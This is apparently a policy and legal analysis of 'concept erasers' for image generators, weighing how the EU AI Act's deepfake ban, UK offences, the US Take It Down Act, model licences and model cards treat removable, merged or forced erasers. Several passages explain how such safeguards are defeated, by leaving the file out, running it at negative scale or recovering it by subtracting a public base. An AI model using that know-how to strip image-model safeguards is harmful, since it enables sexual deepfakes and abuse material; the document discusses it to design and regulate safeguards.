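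Obligations should depend on who controls the adapters. For styles and other matters of taste, offering an eraser is enough. Services open to the public, especially those for children, should turn erasers on by default. Where the harm is serious, hosts should be required to prevent users from removing the eraser. Developers should keep the most dangerous capabilities out of open weights as far as the methods allow.

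### The EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools

None of the provisions below mentions concept erasers by name, so any claim about how they apply to erasers is an inference from their wording.

The most demanding of them is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and its ban on sexual deepfake tools has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

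For a provider, which places a system on the market or puts it into service, the ban applies in two situations. In one, the system is intended to make such material. In the other, three things are true together:

1. The system's design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
2. A user can get that outcome without "significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

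If a publisher releases a capable image editor with open weights and a nudity eraser as a separate file, a user can reach the forbidden outcome by leaving the eraser out, which requires no modification or technical work. Under the amendment's recitals, which explain its purpose, providers should also take account of foreseeable ways to get round a safeguard without significant modification. The optional file is therefore unlikely to count as an adequate safeguard by itself.

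Merging the eraser into the model improves the publisher's position, because a user would have to train the model further or obtain other weights to restore the erased concept. It is uncertain whether such training is a "significant" modification. It changes the model's weights, which favours the publisher, but a hobbyist can do it on a gaming computer. If the publisher also offers an unerased edition, an authority would probably assess that edition separately, and offering the merged one wouldn't excuse it.

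A hosted service that forces the eraser to load has a better argument still, but probably not a sufficient one. The European Union's recitals list possible safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection. The list is open-ended, so an eraser could qualify as one measure among several, but it would still have to work. Lyu and colleagues' nudity eraser left about one in seven exposed body parts, which is hard to call reliable prevention. Forced loading also does not correct misuse after someone reports it, so the service needs a way to receive reports and act on them.

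A nudity eraser also suppresses images that the ban permits: explicit images with the depicted person's consent, nudes of nobody identifiable, and cartoonish depictions. It does so because it can't detect consent or identity. A provider whose system is meant for intimate images of real people has to include a way to collect and demonstrate consent, which no eraser can supply.

The ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who removes a nudity eraser to paint classical statues doesn't break it, even if the provider should have installed better safeguards. The AI Act also excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, so other laws have to deal with most people who generate such images at home.

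It is less clear how far the ban applies to a file of weights on its own. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a general-purpose model is not an AI system until someone combines it with further components. A weights file alone may therefore not count as a system, though an app with a prompt box does. But the recitals mention open-source releases when discussing reasonable corrective measures, so publishers can't assume that openness exempts them. A publisher can't recall copies, so a corrected version and a public warning might be all that a regulator could reasonably ask for.

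According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, and a company with a turnover of €1 billion up to €70 million.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

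The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can follow them. Portnoff and Simpson write that Thorn helped secure provisions on documenting how companies remove child abuse material from training data, and on treating such material as a systemic risk. An eraser can't satisfy a provision about training data, because it changes neither the data nor what the model learned from them. At most, a developer could record it as an additional measure.

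The code's documentation measures don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the models pose systemic risk, so many open image generators are probably exempt. A model with a non-commercial licence probably isn't exempt, because that licence restricts how people may use the model.

How the Commission tests a model matters as much as what the developer documents. A separate EU implementing regulation covers the Commission's access to general-purpose models for evaluation, including through independent experts. An evaluator limited to a website can test the eraser in its default state, but one with access to the weights could also set the eraser's scale to 0 and measure what an ordinary downloader would get.

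### UK offences for making and supplying generators

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two criminal offences that could apply to image generators, and they treat safeguards very differently. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the UK government's page on it.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images" (sexual deepfakes). A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the maker or supplier intended it for this use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company officers who consented to the offence can be liable as well as the company.

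A general-purpose generator with a sensible description would often fall outside this offence. A supplier charged with it would have a defence if they proved that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. An optional eraser would be one step, but because the defence requires all reasonable steps, a prosecutor could ask why the supplier didn't merge the eraser into the model, filter the training data or screen the output. A service that forces an eraser to load, scans its pictures and closes abusive accounts would have a much stronger defence. Both conclusions are inferences from the wording.

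Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of possessing, making, adapting or supplying generators of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The official text marks the section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the offence covers the whole of the UK.

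Taking reasonable steps is not a defence to this offence, which depends on whether someone made or adapted a generator to create such images. Attaching a removable eraser wouldn't excuse someone who did. An eraser might support a developer's claim that they made a general-purpose model for lawful uses, but the offence doesn't require developers to attach one. People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, that it was made or adapted to create such images.

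The same wording is also relevant to erasers for abuse material. Someone who trains one to prevent abuse isn't making it for creating abuse images, but saving a reversed copy in order to produce them probably counts as adapting a thing for that use. The law would then treat the two files differently because they were made for different purposes, even though they differ only in a sign.

Both sections exempt a site that only stores files for its users, provided it didn't know that a file was such a generator and removes it promptly once it finds out. An eraser doesn't affect whether a site qualifies. The exemption doesn't clearly cover a site that runs the model and produces the pictures, since that goes beyond storage.

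### Publishing pictures under the US Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act regulates the publication of intimate images, not the design of image generators. According to the National Law Review, it makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images without consent, and requires platforms to have a process for removing them. The removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026. Platforms must remove an image and its identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*.

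An eraser can't satisfy this duty, whether optional, merged or compulsory. Even if a site forces a perfect nudity eraser onto its own generator, a user can still upload a deepfake made elsewhere, and the site has to take it down on request. The eraser could only reduce the number of requests. The eraser is also irrelevant to the crime, which depends on what someone published and not on the settings of the program that made it.

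Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the removal duty covers websites, apps and services that provide a forum for user-generated content. A site like Civitai, where people post their pictures, probably provides such a forum, but a generator that someone runs at home does not.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, has also sent warning letters to AI services that undress people in photographs, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. The FTC (2026) accepts complaints about platforms that have no process for removal requests. But a warning under this Act concerns what a service does with published images, and a service could have a good removal process without having an eraser.

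### Licences that require filters

A removable eraser could count for most in contracts, because a licence can place a duty on whoever controls which adapters load. Black Forest Labs publishes weights for its FLUX models that people can run themselves, and attaches conditions to their use. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require customers either to maintain content filtering measures that prevent unlawful or infringing content, or to review the model's output for such content before distributing it.

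The terms describe the filtering measures by their purpose, which includes preventing the creation of unlawful content. A customer could argue that an eraser qualifies while it stays loaded, because it does prevent creation. Being removable doesn't disqualify it, since the customer has promised to maintain the measure and breaks the contract by unloading it. But an eraser for Snoopy covers only one character, and "unlawful or infringing content" includes thousands of others as well as deepfakes and abuse material, so an eraser would probably have to supplement a broader filter. A customer who reviews every picture before distribution needs neither.

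The non-commercial licence for another model, FLUX.2 [klein], also permits use only with content filters or an alternative. Black Forest Labs extends this condition to derivatives, so it still applies to someone who adds a LoRA.

Enforcement is harder. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model's repository includes filters, and the company may approach known deployers at random to check that they use filters or manual review. These checks give businesses a reason to comply, because they could lose their licence, but the company can't check home users it doesn't know about.

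Licences also become less effective as models spread. Casper and colleagues cite research that found datasets with non-commercial licences reappearing in derivative works with commercial licences. Someone who gets a FLUX derivative from a third-party site may never see the original terms. A filter clause is therefore useful for businesses that can be identified and located, but an eraser that satisfies it shouldn't count as protection against everyone else who has the weights.

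### Voluntary commitments

Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which Civitai, Stability AI and others adopted, cover three stages of a model's life. Developers should source training data responsibly and test models for their ability to produce abuse material. Those who deploy models should assess them before hosting and apply safeguards. After deployment, companies should remove harmful models and services from their platforms and keep their safeguards up to date.

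For open models, the principles generally favour keeping the capability out. Thorn recommends that developers make their best efforts not to train an open image model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content. It rates the expected effect as "significant", the higher of two grades. Adding a removable eraser doesn't meet this recommendation, because the model has still learned both.

In their 2025 update, Portnoff and Simpson say they want companies to apply the safeguards they use for closed models to open ones too, such as clean training data, ways for users to report problems, and documented misuse testing. A company that forces an eraser to load on its own service but publishes the same weights without it would fall short of that standard. Publishing the eraser as an optional file would narrow the gap only for users who choose to load it.

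These commitments carry no fines, and companies report their own progress. A pledge to "deploy concept erasers" could therefore mean any of the four duties. A more precise pledge would state the share of generations on which the eraser ran, whether users could disable it, and whether the company also distributed the weights without it. Outsiders could compare this information from year to year.

### Publishing, sharing or withholding an eraser

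Disclosure rules raise the question of whether the eraser itself should be public. Publication is the right default for erasers that remove artists' styles or cartoon characters, because reversing the erasure does little harm.

An eraser for adult nudity is harder to judge, because people can use nude images to abuse someone. But the eraser helps teachers and small services, and the law in many countries allows researchers to test it. If the developer trained it only from the model's own predictions, publishing it probably does more good than harm, unless tests show that applying the file in reverse makes a rare output common.

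Erasers that target child abuse material directly should be treated separately, because an ordinary laboratory can't lawfully test them in reverse. Developers can instead publish erasers for broader lawful concepts, such as nudity. These suppress much of the same material, and outsiders can test them. A school's picture tool doesn't need a more specific eraser.

Hosts that force erasers to load have a better claim to the specific files. Vetting should establish that the host:

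- generates pictures only on its own servers;
- never lets a user choose the eraser's scale;
- checks uploaded adapters for copies of the file;
- keeps the file out of any weights it publishes, because subtracting a public base would reveal it;
- allows outsiders to test the service.

This arrangement favours large companies that can afford the vetting, and it depends on every recipient keeping the file secure, because a leaked file cannot be recalled. These drawbacks are acceptable only for concepts where reversing the erasure could do severe harm.

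Withholding the file from everyone makes sense when no recipient can test it, or when a developer trained it on pictures of abuse, which only authorised bodies could lawfully do. Lawful testing may become easier, as the EU's amendment allows systems to be used for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) where national law provides a defence. A UK government factsheet on the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act* also described a power to let approved organisations possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. An approved laboratory could test a restricted eraser, including at negative scales, and publish only whether it passed.

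### What a model card should disclose

A model card is a short document that describes a model, and most open models have one. In its principles, Thorn asks developers to include a section on child safety. A useful card for an eraser would show who can switch the safeguard off and what happens when they do. The table shows entries for an imaginary Van Gogh eraser.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
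| Default state | Off in the download; on for every request in the hosted service |
| Removability | Anyone with the download can leave the file out; users of the hosted service cannot |
| Unerased base | Public, and free to download |
| Target and surrogate | Van Gogh's style; empty prompt |
| Tested base models | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 |
| Tested scales | 0.5, 1 and 2, with 2 recommended; −1 and −0.3 also tested |
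| Runtime gate | Required; without it, other styles suffer more |
| Results | Share of pictures that a named classifier recognises as Van Gogh, with and without the eraser, and the change to other artists' styles |
| After further training | Not tested |
| Tester | The developer; no outside check |

The first three entries matter most to someone choosing a safeguard and are the easiest for developers to leave out. A claim such as "Reduces Van Gogh's style by 90%" may be true of the hosted service but meaningless for the download. If a publisher merges the eraser, the entry on removability should mention that further training might undo it, and the entry on the unerased base becomes the most important on the card.

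The card should list the scales tested, because a result at one scale doesn't carry over to another. It should also give the detector, the number of denoising steps and the number of pictures per prompt, since each can change a reported failure rate. Marking a setting "not tested" is useful because readers might otherwise assume the eraser worked there.

Kale and colleagues warn that transparency can also help offenders, because disclosing missing safeguards on a model card can lead them to a vulnerable model. For dangerous concepts, a developer should therefore share the prompts that defeat the eraser, and any results at negative scales, only with vetted testers. The card should still state whether the eraser is on by default, whether users can remove it, and whether a public base model exists. An offender can discover all three in a few minutes, so hiding them would mainly mislead honest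 buyers.

A card does little if nothing depends on it. Kale and colleagues hope that filling in a card will make developers pause and reassess their safeguards, but they note that people can still release a model with no safeguards. They add that outside auditors lack good ways to assess a whole system and that companies may have little incentive to give auditors access.

Hosting sites could supply some of the missing pressure. Portnoff and Simpson describe hosting and search as underused points for preventing harm, because sites don't consistently evaluate models before listing them. A site could refuse to list an eraser without a completed card and check some of the entries automatically. For the imaginary eraser, it would install the package, leave every setting unchanged, request an image of a village in the style of Van Gogh, and compare the result with the stated default. The same test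 works for any harmless concept. Sites could repeat it for each new version, because an update can accidentally switch a default off.
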